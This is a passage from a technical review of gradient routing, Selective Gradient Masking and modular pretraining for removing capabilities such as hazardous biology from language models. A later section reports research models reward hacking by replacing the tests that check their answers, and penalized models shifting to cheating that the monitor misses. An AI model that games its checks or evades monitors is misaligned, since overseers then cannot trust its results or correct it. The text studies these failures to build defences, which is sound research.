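The 2024 method sets the second gradient to zero. This stops *w* from learning, because its gradient passes through *z*. But the gradient for *v* doesn't pass through *z*, so forget data still changes the output weights of neurons that are supposed to learn nothing from it. The mask also stops gradients from flowing through this neuron to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients for every parameter there, including those in the forget region.

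Selective Gradient Masking instead calculates every gradient in full and then discards those for parameters outside the region. The forget data changes neither *w* nor *v*, and the region receives correct gradients.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article a topic. The biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. A random 10% of the other articles were treated as labelled retain data and the rest as unlabelled. The region consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and 1 of the 32 attention heads in each layer.

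Shilov and colleagues compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for the usual number of steps, so they trained more on the remaining articles.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. A more useful measure is the compute ratio:

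$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{C(\ell_{\text{model}})}{C(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Here *C*(*ℓ*) is the amount of computation that ordinary training needs to reach a loss of *ℓ*. Suppose an ordinary model's loss after *s* steps is 10*s*<sup>−0.1</sup>, and training ends after 20,000 steps at a loss of 3.71. A modified model that ends at 4.00 has a loss only 8% higher, but the ordinary model reached 4.00 after about 9,500 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.48.

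Shilov and colleagues report one minus this ratio, which they call a compute penalty. The table converts their results to compute ratios.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

The compute cost on general topics was therefore 5%. (The paper's introduction gives 6%, but the results section and the calculation behind it give 5%.)

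Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because that filter removed nearly as much biology by this measure and kept most of the neighbouring knowledge. Comparing the models throughout training gives better evidence for masking. Whenever the masked model and a filtered model had the same loss on the neighbouring subjects, the masked model was worse at biology. Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they removed military history and warfare instead.

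The 2024 style of masking did much worse in the same test. Its final losses roughly matched those the weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training.

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model's biology loss fell to that of a model trained normally on all the data.

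| Removal method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

This is strong evidence that little usable biology remained outside the region. The masked model relearned biology no faster than the filtered models, which are a suitable baseline because they had never trained on the biology articles. The 92 million tokens are also equivalent to about two-thirds of all the biology text in the training data.

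The masked model was slightly worse at general topics, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss was about the same as the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so ablation had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

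The same settings are much less useful for restricting biology to vetted users. Even before ablation, the masked model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, probably because such a small region could not learn the subject well. The ratio before ablation rose to 0.70 when the region had 256 neurons per layer and biology text could also update the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and the neurons' output weights. After ablation, the ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.01 under the strict settings. A developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full model and more complete removal of biology.

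All these results use loss as a proxy for ability. The increase in loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than caused by a few extreme failures, but the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills. Biology also probably made up more of the text than a real hazardous topic would. Even if a capability were completely removed, a user could still put the missing information in the prompt.

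### One training run for many sets of capabilities

A company may want to offer virology to one customer, cybersecurity to another and neither to the general public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, adapted gradient routing for this purpose. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. A layer's output is

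$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, a large block of neurons that is always on, and the other *E<sub>i</sub>* are the modules. The switch *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label on each batch of text determines the switches, and after training the operator sets them.

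A batch from a restricted subject runs through the core and that subject's module. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parts of the network learn from it only with a probability the paper calls auxiliary spread. A batch of general text always trains the core. With a second probability, called core robustness, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns from the batch.

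Raising auxiliary spread improves quality but weakens isolation. Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. After fine-tuning on a few stories about each removed topic, the ratio on those topics was 0.78 with a spread of 0 and 0.97 with a spread of 1. So when the core always learns from restricted text, deleting the module removes very little that a user can't quickly restore.

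The core robustness setting is meant to make the core work equally well with a module on or off. When it was 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general stories. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, the core always trained with a module on and came to rely on having one, so switching off every module cut the ratio to 0.79.

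Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.3 and the core robustness to 0.5, then compared the method with three alternatives. The first trains a separate model on filtered data for each set of capabilities. The second trains a core model on general text, then fine-tunes a small adapter for each restricted topic. The third, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to give uncertain predictions on forget data.

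| Method | General topics | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things, so a ratio of 0.78 on a removed topic doesn't mean that filtering failed.

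### Results with 800 million parameters

The children's stories are much simpler than the subjects a company would want to restrict, so Roland and colleagues also trained 800-million-parameter models on more realistic data. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers prepared the general papers the same way as the restricted ones so that differences in format wouldn't be mistaken for differences in knowledge.

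Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. With every document labelled, training one GRAM model took about a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models, one without any restricted subject and four with one each. The GRAM model closely matched them on general text, the retained subject and the removed subjects. Removed subjects were also much harder to restore than after MaxEnt, where fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each subject undid most of the effect. A more determined attacker could use far more data.

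But the adapters did about as well as GRAM and are simpler to train. If every document has a correct label, a developer can get a similar result by leaving the restricted text out of the main training run and adding it afterwards. The argument for masking gradients throughout training therefore depends partly on what happens to documents without labels and partly on how well modules work together.

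GRAM's modules worked better together than adapters did. Switching on all four modules left performance on virology about the same as with the virology module alone, whereas adding up four adapters made every subject worse. The result for modules is surprising because no training batch had used more than one. If it holds for every combination, one training run with four modules gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 sets of capabilities, which would take 16 runs with filtering. Roland and colleagues don't know why modules combine better than adapters.

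An operator can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As the multiplier rose, performance on the module's subject improved steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text didn't change. In the children's-story model, the method also worked with up to 20 modules. Removal became slightly less complete as the number of modules grew, perhaps because each topic had less data.

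### Scaling to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, then kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for filtering, adapters and GRAM, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed high.

Their tentative explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, so they lose more when the subject is left out. This would be good news for control, because clean removal matters most in the most capable models.

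The removed subjects also seemed harder to restore in larger models, but part of that trend comes from the test, because every model was fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly 22% of the smallest model's original data on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. The 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter results also come from single runs.

One exception to the trend is at 5 billion parameters, where GRAM's performance on virology jumped well above the filtered model's. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in training. Large training batches don't fit in memory, so the program processes them in pieces and adds up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM runs, the way it did this weakened the modules' learning, and they compensated by showing the restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the problem but kept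 the extra repetitions, so the virology module learned more than they intended.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Without extra repetitions, the fix raised the ratio on virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the ratio on removed subjects. The jump at 5 billion parameters is therefore not evidence that modules learn their subjects better in larger models. Roland and colleagues expect a corrected run to give results close to those of filtering.

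### Capabilities that overlap

Masks control where a model learns from an example, but they can't make two subjects independent. Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a short code. They trained it only on the digits 5 to 9, but a second network could rebuild both those digits and 0 to 4 from the code, with an average error of 0.08. The curves and strokes learned from 5 to 9 are enough to describe 0 to 4.

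Confining the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code required both gradient masks and a penalty that pushed the code's values towards zero. The error when rebuilding 0 to 4 from the other half was then 0.32, while the error for 5 to 9 stayed at 0.08. Like the digits, biology and medicine overlap. The weakly filtered Wikipedia model got slightly worse at medicine and other subjects close to biology just because it hadn't seen the biology articles, so even a perfect removal of biology would probably make a model somewhat worse at those subjects.

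Masking can reduce the overlap, though. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six copies of the Wikipedia model with Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They didn't ablate the region afterwards. The more masked training a model had, the more its final layer separated biology from other text, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

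They then applied three post-hoc unlearning methods to all six models and compared the damage to performance on other subjects at the same increase in biology loss. With two methods, the damage on unrelated subjects was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the model trained without masks. With the third, it was about three-quarters as large, and the error ranges overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, separation clearly reduced the damage with only two of the three methods. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masked training may also have changed the models in other ways, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

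### Masking after pre-training

Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it, to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would preserve or erode the separation between modules. Both are plausible, and erosion might happen if later training added to the core some knowledge that had been only in a module.

Gradient routing can at least work as part of this later training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze a finished model and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles, but it could earn the reward by cheating, for example by replacing the test that checked its answer. Whenever a monitor flagged an answer as cheating,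 training on that answer updated only the neurons marked for deletion.

The full 8-billion-parameter model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the chosen neurons reduced cheating of any kind almost to zero, even though the monitor could detect only one type. The model also solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. When the model was trained without masks, deleting the same neurons left it cheating about 22% of the time.

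These experiments also showed that Adam can cancel much of the effect of masks that make a region's gradients larger or smaller overall, because the optimizer rescales each weight's updates. Ward and colleagues avoided this by basing the rescaling on the unmasked gradients.

The approach still failed in a few tests, where the full model learned only to cheat and so produced no honest answers to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the neurons marked for deletion, because unflagged answers train those neurons as well as the ones that are kept. To counter this, the researchers gave the model extra practice with the marked neurons switched off. Without this practice, performance on the intended task fell nearly to zero in two of six simple environments, but the practice made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles.

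*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar masking rule to mixture-of-experts models, sending hazardous text to experts that a developer can later delete. It also freezes the layers that all tokens share, so neither experiment tests whether a separation created during pre-training survives when later training updates the whole model.

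## Whether unlabelled data strengthens the chosen region

Gradient masks act only on labelled text, and no large collection of text is completely labelled. For example, a paragraph about dangerous viruses may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

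If a filter misses a document, the whole network trains on it as usual. The same happens with gradient masking, except that the network now contains a region that already specializes in the subject. Cloud and colleagues proposed that this region takes up most of what the missed documents teach, an effect they called absorption. (Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, uses the word for something different.)

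### The proposed chain of causes

In its full form, the hypothesis has three links, and each makes its own prediction.

| Link | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Labelled text makes the region useful for a topic | Deleting the region harms the whole topic, including examples unlike the labelled ones |
| Unlabelled text on the topic then uses the region | The effect disappears if the region is off while the network processes unlabelled text |
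| Gradients from that text strengthen the region, and the rest of the network learns little | The region improves as it trains on unlabelled text, and the network relearns the topic slowly once the region is gone |

The last link combines two claims, that unlabelled data strengthens the chosen region and that the rest of the network doesn't learn the topic. The second can be true without the first. If the region already predicts the unlabelled text well, little error remains, so no part of the network learns much. The topic then stays out of the rest of the network, but the region doesn't get any stronger. Cloud and colleagues claimed only that the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features, and mentioned strengthening as a possibility. Shilov and colleagues proposed the stronger claim that localization reinforces itself.

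A developer who only wants to delete a capability can rely on the weaker claim. The stronger claim matters if the developer also wants to offer the full model to vetted users, because when labels are scarce, the region has to learn most of the subject from unlabelled text.

### Early experiments with few labels

In an experiment on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the stories about trees and treated the others as ordinary text. Whenever any labels were missing, deleting the region removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories did. This was still true after they fine-tuned the models on 64 tree stories.

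A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports the claim that the region has to be active on unlabelled text. The DEMix model had one expert for labelled tree stories and another for everything else, and only one was active at a time. Unless every tree story was labelled, deleting the tree expert improved performance on tree stories. The other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories, so it could learn about trees too. The two designs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

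Very narrow labels also had broad effects. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined the gradients for a single token, "California", to one number in the running total that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed. The virology experiment gave a similar result. The lasting increase in loss was 0.18 with the 20 routed tokens included in the calculation and 0.17 without them.

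The last of the 2024 experiments used reinforcement learning to train a small network with two experts to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. Its developers wanted it to reach only the diamond, but they could see which one it had reached in only some of the attempts. They used those attempts to update only the matching expert, and the others to update the whole network. With labels for 5% of the squares, the diamond expert on its own did about as well as competing methods with six times as many labels, and it beat them even at 1%.

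These results are good evidence that a region can become useful for more than its labelled examples, but weaker evidence of where the gradients from unlabelled examples went.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text taught the rest of the network. They trained models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and withheld the labels from a random share of the Spanish stories. Leakage is

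$$\text{leakage}=\frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

where *N*<sub>unlabelled</sub> is the number of Spanish tokens without labels. *N*<sub>equivalent</sub> is the number of Spanish tokens that would make an ordinary model as good at Spanish as the masked model is after deletion. To find it, the researchers trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then interpolated between the two models whose Spanish loss was closest.

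Suppose ordinary models reach a Spanish loss of 5.0 with 0.5 million Spanish tokens and 4.6 with 1 million. A masked model with a loss of 4.7 is three-quarters of the way between them, so it does as well as an ordinary model trained on 0.875 million Spanish tokens. If the masked model trained on 100 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, its leakage is 0.875/100, or about 0.9%.

In the real experiment, a 64-million-parameter model trained with 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

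A leakage of 0.7% could leave more than 0.7% of the capability, because a model learns far more from its first million tokens of Spanish than from its hundredth million. Even 965,000 tokens may teach it a fair amount.

The leakage measurement may also be too low. Deleting a region can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has much of the knowledge. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers trained a small correction to the model's outputs to remove this effect, but they left it out of the leakage measurements to simplify comparisons between model sizes. The relearning test on their Wikipedia model is a better check for surviving knowledge, though they didn't deliberately withhold any labels for that model.

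Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The region had 64 neurons per layer throughout, so its share of each layer fell from an eighth to a thirty-second. This is encouraging because a developer would want to set aside only a small region of a large model. But the largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the equivalent number of leaked tokens grew unless leakage fell more than eightfold.

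Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the classifier wrongly flagged English stories. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did at most combinations of the two error rates, and its advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. Filtering did just as well when every Spanish story was labelled. Masking usually left the model worse at English, but the gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

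### Gradients inside and outside the region

To see whether unlabelled text really strengthens the region, Shilov and colleagues compared the size of the gradient with the size of the weights:

$$r=\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

With no masks applied, individual Spanish test stories gave a higher *r* in the region than in the rest of the network, while English stories gave a lower one. The region's *r* was also much higher for Spanish than for English, as the hypothesis predicts.

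The results for the rest of the network fit less well. There, *r* was only slightly lower for Spanish stories than for English ones, so an unlabelled Spanish story would still change those weights a good deal. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size, so large changes outside the region might teach the network very little Spanish. They didn't test this.

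Even when *r* is high in the region, most of the change can happen elsewhere. Suppose the region's weights have a length of 1 and a gradient of 0.1, while the other weights have a length of 20 and a gradient of 1. The region's *r* is twice as high (0.1 against 0.05), but the gradient outside it is ten times as large.

The evidence is also limited because the researchers measured the model's gradients after it had trained with a label on every Spanish story. The measurements show that a specialized region would receive a strong signal from unlabelled Spanish, but not that such text strengthens the region over a training run.

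### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested their modules on a harder problem, with 400-million-parameter models and the same four restricted subjects. They removed the labels from half of the training text. When a batch had no label, every module was on and the whole network learned from it. For comparison, they trained a filtered model and a model with adapters, both of which treated unlabelled text as general text.

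With every module deleted, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the filtered model and the one with adapters, so masking removed much more of the capability. On general text, the ratio was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering. To get good results, the researchers had to change the design that worked with complete labels, shrinking each module from 10% of the ordinary layer's width to 1.25%, and the core to 95%.

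The core learned from all of the unlabelled half of the restricted text and, because auxiliary spread was 0.5, from about half of the labelled batches too, or at least three-quarters of the restricted text in total. The filtered model trained on only half of that text but ended up better at those subjects, so the core's weaker performance can't be explained by less exposure to the text. Something about having the modules active must have changed what the core learned.

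Roland and colleagues suggest absorption as the likely cause of this, but say they haven't tested it directly. The core might instead have learned part of each subject in a form that works only with the module on. The score of 0.60 was measured before any attempt to restore the subjects, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing or a little fine-tuning would make it usable again.

### Two adapters and an imperfect monitor

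In these language-model tests, the missing labels were a random sample. The reinforcement-learning study by Ward and colleagues, published in October 2026, is a harder test because its monitor misses whole types of behaviour. The table shows how their method, GRAFT, trains its two adapters, which are sets of added neurons.

| Training answer | Adapter to keep | Adapter to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | No update | Double update |
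| Not flagged | Normal update | Normal update |
| Practice with the second adapter off | Normal update | No update |

The monitor never changes the reward, because if it did, the model could get more reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The double update also keeps training from indirectly favouring undetected cheating. Without it, training would reinforce flagged cheating only about half as strongly as unflagged cheating.

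The smallest models had 135 million parameters and trained on six simple tasks. In each task, an unintended shortcut earned extra reward, and the monitor detected only some forms of it. When Ward and colleagues penalized or filtered out flagged answers, the models switched to the forms the monitor didn't detect. With GRAFT, the full models also took shortcuts, but they didn't learn to avoid the monitor. Deleting the second adapter removed nearly all the shortcuts, including the undetected forms. The GRAFT models often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. Their training also included some penalties, because the practice answers, about a fifth of the total, came from the same tasks with a penalty for flagged shortcuts.

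The researchers then weakened the monitor so that it flagged only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the answers it would normally flag. GRAFT produced fewer shortcuts than a penalty at every level, and often greatly reduced them even at 10%.

The 8-billion-parameter model solved the arithmetic puzzles described in the previous section. It cheated in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in 1.6% after training with GRAFT and deletion. A penalty on flagged answers eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model then cheated in another way in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

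The adapter marked for deletion had learned a fairly general tendency to cheat. With it on, the model cheated in 40% of answers on a different set of programming problems, usually by a method that couldn't have worked in the puzzles. The rate was 12% for the original model and 10% after deletion. But on four out of five prompt variants that looked less like the training prompts, the full model cheated about as often as the original, and deleting the adapter lowered its task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

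When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. This simpler method adds a request for misbehaviour to the training prompts and drops it afterwards.

The largest test trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks, without reinforcement learning. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. Ward and colleagues then gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt that encouraged cheating. With the chosen region deleted, it never cheated. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same adapters but no masks cheated on about 80%. The masked model solved as many tasks honestly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data.

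Without that prompt, most methods led to cheating on less than about 5% of tasks, and the adapters trained without masks solved more tasks than the adapters trained with masks. Each result comes from a single training run.

The cheating rate of zero is lower than absorption alone would produce. If the deleted adapter had only absorbed everything about cheating, the remaining model should have cheated about as often as the perfectly filtered one. The kept adapter may have learned to suppress cheating, perhaps to offset too strong a push towards it from the deleted adapter.

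GRAFT can also leave undetected cheating in place if that cheating relies on different features from the detected cheating.

### Less exploration, inoculation or absorption

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the kept adapter learns so little from undetected cheating.

The model may produce less undetected cheating because, in reinforcement learning, a model that already earns the reward through detected cheating has little to gain from finding another way. This explanation fits the arithmetic puzzles, where undetected kinds of cheating never became established during training. It can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because the training examples there were fixed in advance. It also doesn't fit the small tasks in which the model kept producing undetected shortcuts throughout training.

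Alternatively, undetected cheating may occur but cause only small updates. If the adapter marked for deletion already makes a cheating answer likely, the model has little left to learn from it. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation and distinguish it from absorption, in which a larger share of each update goes to that adapter.

The earlier pathway race separates the last two effects. Suppose the chosen region and the rest of the network are two pathways with a shared target of 1. Labelled data has raised the region to 0.8 and left the rest at 0.01. Both then learn from unlabelled data until the error is zero.

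| Situation | Where the rest of the network ends |
|---|---|
| No labelled data, so both start at 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Region starts at 0.8, equal updates | 0.105 |
| Region starts at 0.8, updates proportional to strength | 0.012 |

When the chosen region and the rest of the network get equal updates, the rest learns less only because the region has already removed most of the error. This effect is inoculation. The further drop from 0.105 to 0.012 is absorption, which happens only when the stronger pathway gets the larger updates.

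Equal updates can happen in practice. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds a correction to an existing weight matrix *W*. If two unrestricted corrections share one matrix, the layer uses *W* + Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>, and the gradients for Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are always identical. Unlabelled data then updates both equally, however specialized one has become. Real LoRA corrections are more restricted, so the effect should be weaker. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localized behaviour less well than separate neurons, and they suspect this effect is the reason. Roland and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two designs, but every document in their comparison had a label, so the result did not depend on absorption.

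The LoRA result modestly supports absorption, since inoculation alone would work with either design. A comparison in the 32-billion-parameter experiment also modestly supports it. One competing method trained the adapter marked for deletion on labelled cheating, froze it, and then trained the other adapter on everything else. This method did worse than GRAFT, and a frozen adapter can inoculate but can't absorb.

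The direct evidence is against the idea that unlabelled data strengthens the chosen region. In exploratory trials on the small tasks, Ward and colleagues found that gradient sizes didn't differ strongly between the two adapters, unlike in the Spanish experiment. They give no numbers for these trials, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

The experiments show that labelled data can make a region useful for a broader topic. The DEMix comparison makes it likely that the region also has to be active on unlabelled data. The claim that this data then strengthens the region is still an inference. The low leakage and the results with half the labels missing are consistent with this claim, but also with inoculation.

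### An experiment that could separate them

An experimenter could train a model on labelled data until the chosen region specializes, save that model, and then train four copies of it on the same unlabelled examples in the same order.

| Copy | Region during unlabelled training | What can protect the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| A | On and learning | Inoculation and absorption |
| B | On but frozen | Inoculation |
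| C | Off | Neither |
| D | Replaced by an equally large region trained on another topic | Only the extra capacity |

Using fixed examples rules out differences in exploration. Afterwards, the experimenter would delete the region from every copy and measure how quickly each one relearns the topic, with a model that never saw the topic as the baseline. If A and B relearn equally slowly, inoculation is enough. If B relearns faster than A, the region's continued learning matters.

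That difference could still have two causes, because a learning region also keeps reducing the error. The experimenter could correct for this by lowering copy B's learning rate as the error in copy A falls. Testing the region before and after the unlabelled training would also help. If copy A's region hasn't improved at the topic, the unlabelled data hasn't strengthened it.

For reinforcement learning, the experimenter could record one model's answers and train all four copies on them. Comparing these runs with a second set, in which each copy generates its own answers, would show how much reduced exploration adds to the effect.

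### Labels that cover only part of a capability

A random sample of labels includes some of every common kind of example, but real labels are more likely to miss particular kinds. For example, a classifier trained on English textbooks might overlook laboratory notes in another language, and those notes may have different features from the ones the region has learned.

Spanish is an easy case because almost every word identifies the language, so unlabelled Spanish stories closely resemble labelled ones. Biology in Wikipedia is a more realistic test, because biological facts also appear in medical articles that carry no biology label. The masked model learned less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did at the same level of medical knowledge, so some absorption probably occurs across topics.

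Ward and colleagues found that absorption can fail. In one small task, when they swapped which forms of the shortcut the monitor could detect, the model still took the shortcut in about 60% of cases after deletion. Before training, the swapped monitor would have caught only about a fifth of the shortcuts in that task. In two other tasks, where it would have caught roughly 40% and 70%, the same swap made little difference. Training with a monitor that randomly missed 90% of the detectable cases often led to a shortcut rate below 60%, so which examples have labels probably matters as well as how many do.

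Developers might look for broader labels inside the model. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* used a direction in the model's activations to decide which answers to route. The method worked in a toy programming environment, although that test was confounded, and failed in a realistic environment.

Absorption can also draw in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The number that Cloud and colleagues reserved for "California" became associated with other western states, so deleting it might also harm the model's knowledge of Oregon. A region for dangerous virology could likewise absorb ordinary knowledge about vaccines. Turning the region off while training on labelled harmless text should limit this, but only for the kinds of harmless text that the developer thought to label.

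A developer can check for both problems by deliberately leaving all dangerous text of one kind, such as laboratory notes, unlabelled. After deleting the region, the developer would test how well the model handles laboratory notes, how quickly it relearns them, and how much worse it has become at harmless neighbouring subjects.

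## Modules created by architecture, data division or added experts

Gradient masks control which parameters a labelled example can change. A developer can also divide the network into modules, which are parts that an operator can switch off as a unit. The developer can let each module's function emerge during training, assign each module a subject in advance, or add modules to a finished model and try to move knowledge into them.

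### Modules without assigned roles

In a routing network, a router chooses a sequence of modules for each input from a shared pool, and the router and the modules learn together. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem at the start of training. The router can't choose well among untrained modules, and a module can't specialize until the router sends it similar inputs. Sometimes the routing never settles, and the network does no better than chance. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that lowering the router's learning rate often helps.

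Routing can also settle too early on only one or two modules. This failure, called module collapse, has the same self-reinforcing cause as collapse in mixture-of-experts routers.

Suppose half of the inputs have the answer 1 and the other half have the answer −1, and each of two modules can output only a single number. The modules could get every answer right if each handled one half of the inputs. But if module 1 starts at 0.2 and module 2 at 4, module 1 is closer to both answers, so the router sends it everything, and training moves it to the average, 0. Module 1 is then wrong by 1 on every input, but module 2 is still further from both answers, so the router keeps choosing module 1. If the router occasionally sent module 2 inputs with the answer 1, module 2 would have to fall below 2 before it became the better choice for them.

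Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided collapse without rewarding the network for using its modules evenly. Their method records which modules each training example uses, starting with random choices. It repeatedly tries alternatives for a few examples, keeps the best, and then trains for many steps before changing more assignments.

The method needs many training steps between assignments, as the two-module example shows. Suppose that 55% of module 1's first random batch has the answer 1 and 45% has the answer −1, while module 2 has the reverse. With enough training, the modules settle at 0.1 and −0.1. Each is now slightly better for a different kind of input, so the next round of assignments separates the two kinds completely, and the modules end at 1 and −1. If the method reassigned the examples after one small step, module 2 would still be near 4 and would lose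 all its inputs. The same feedback therefore produces either specialization or collapse, depending on how much each module learns before the examples are reassigned.

Kirsch and colleagues found that collapsed networks fitted the data worse than networks that used all their modules. On a small language-modelling task, choosing one of 15 modules for each word gave a perplexity of 230, compared with 241 for a network that ran the same three modules on every word. Some modules specialized in numerals, sentence beginnings or the word "the". In image classification, the modules improved accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the router had overfitted.

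Nobody chose the modules' roles, so a developer who wanted to remove knowledge of chemistry would still have to search for it, and may find more than one copy. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that a network that uses many modules can still have collapsed in another sense, because several modules may encode the same concept. For control, such duplicates are a bigger problem than idle modules, but the usual tests for collapse miss them because they measure how often the router uses each module.

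### Penalizing connections between clusters

A developer can also encourage modules in an ordinary network by weakening the connections between groups of neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) presented training methods that did this in small networks with little loss of accuracy. The hope was that engineers would find the resulting clusters easier to interpret. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters also specialize. They measured clusterability as

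$$C=\frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}W_{ij}^2}$$

where *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between neurons *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers. The top sum covers only pairs in the same cluster. Suppose a layer has two equal clusters, so that half of its connections stay within a cluster. If those weights have a size of 2 and the rest have a size of 1, *C* is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With random weights it would be about 0.5. Ordinary training hardly improves on that: the best division the researchers found in a network trained on small photographs had a *C* of about 0.6.

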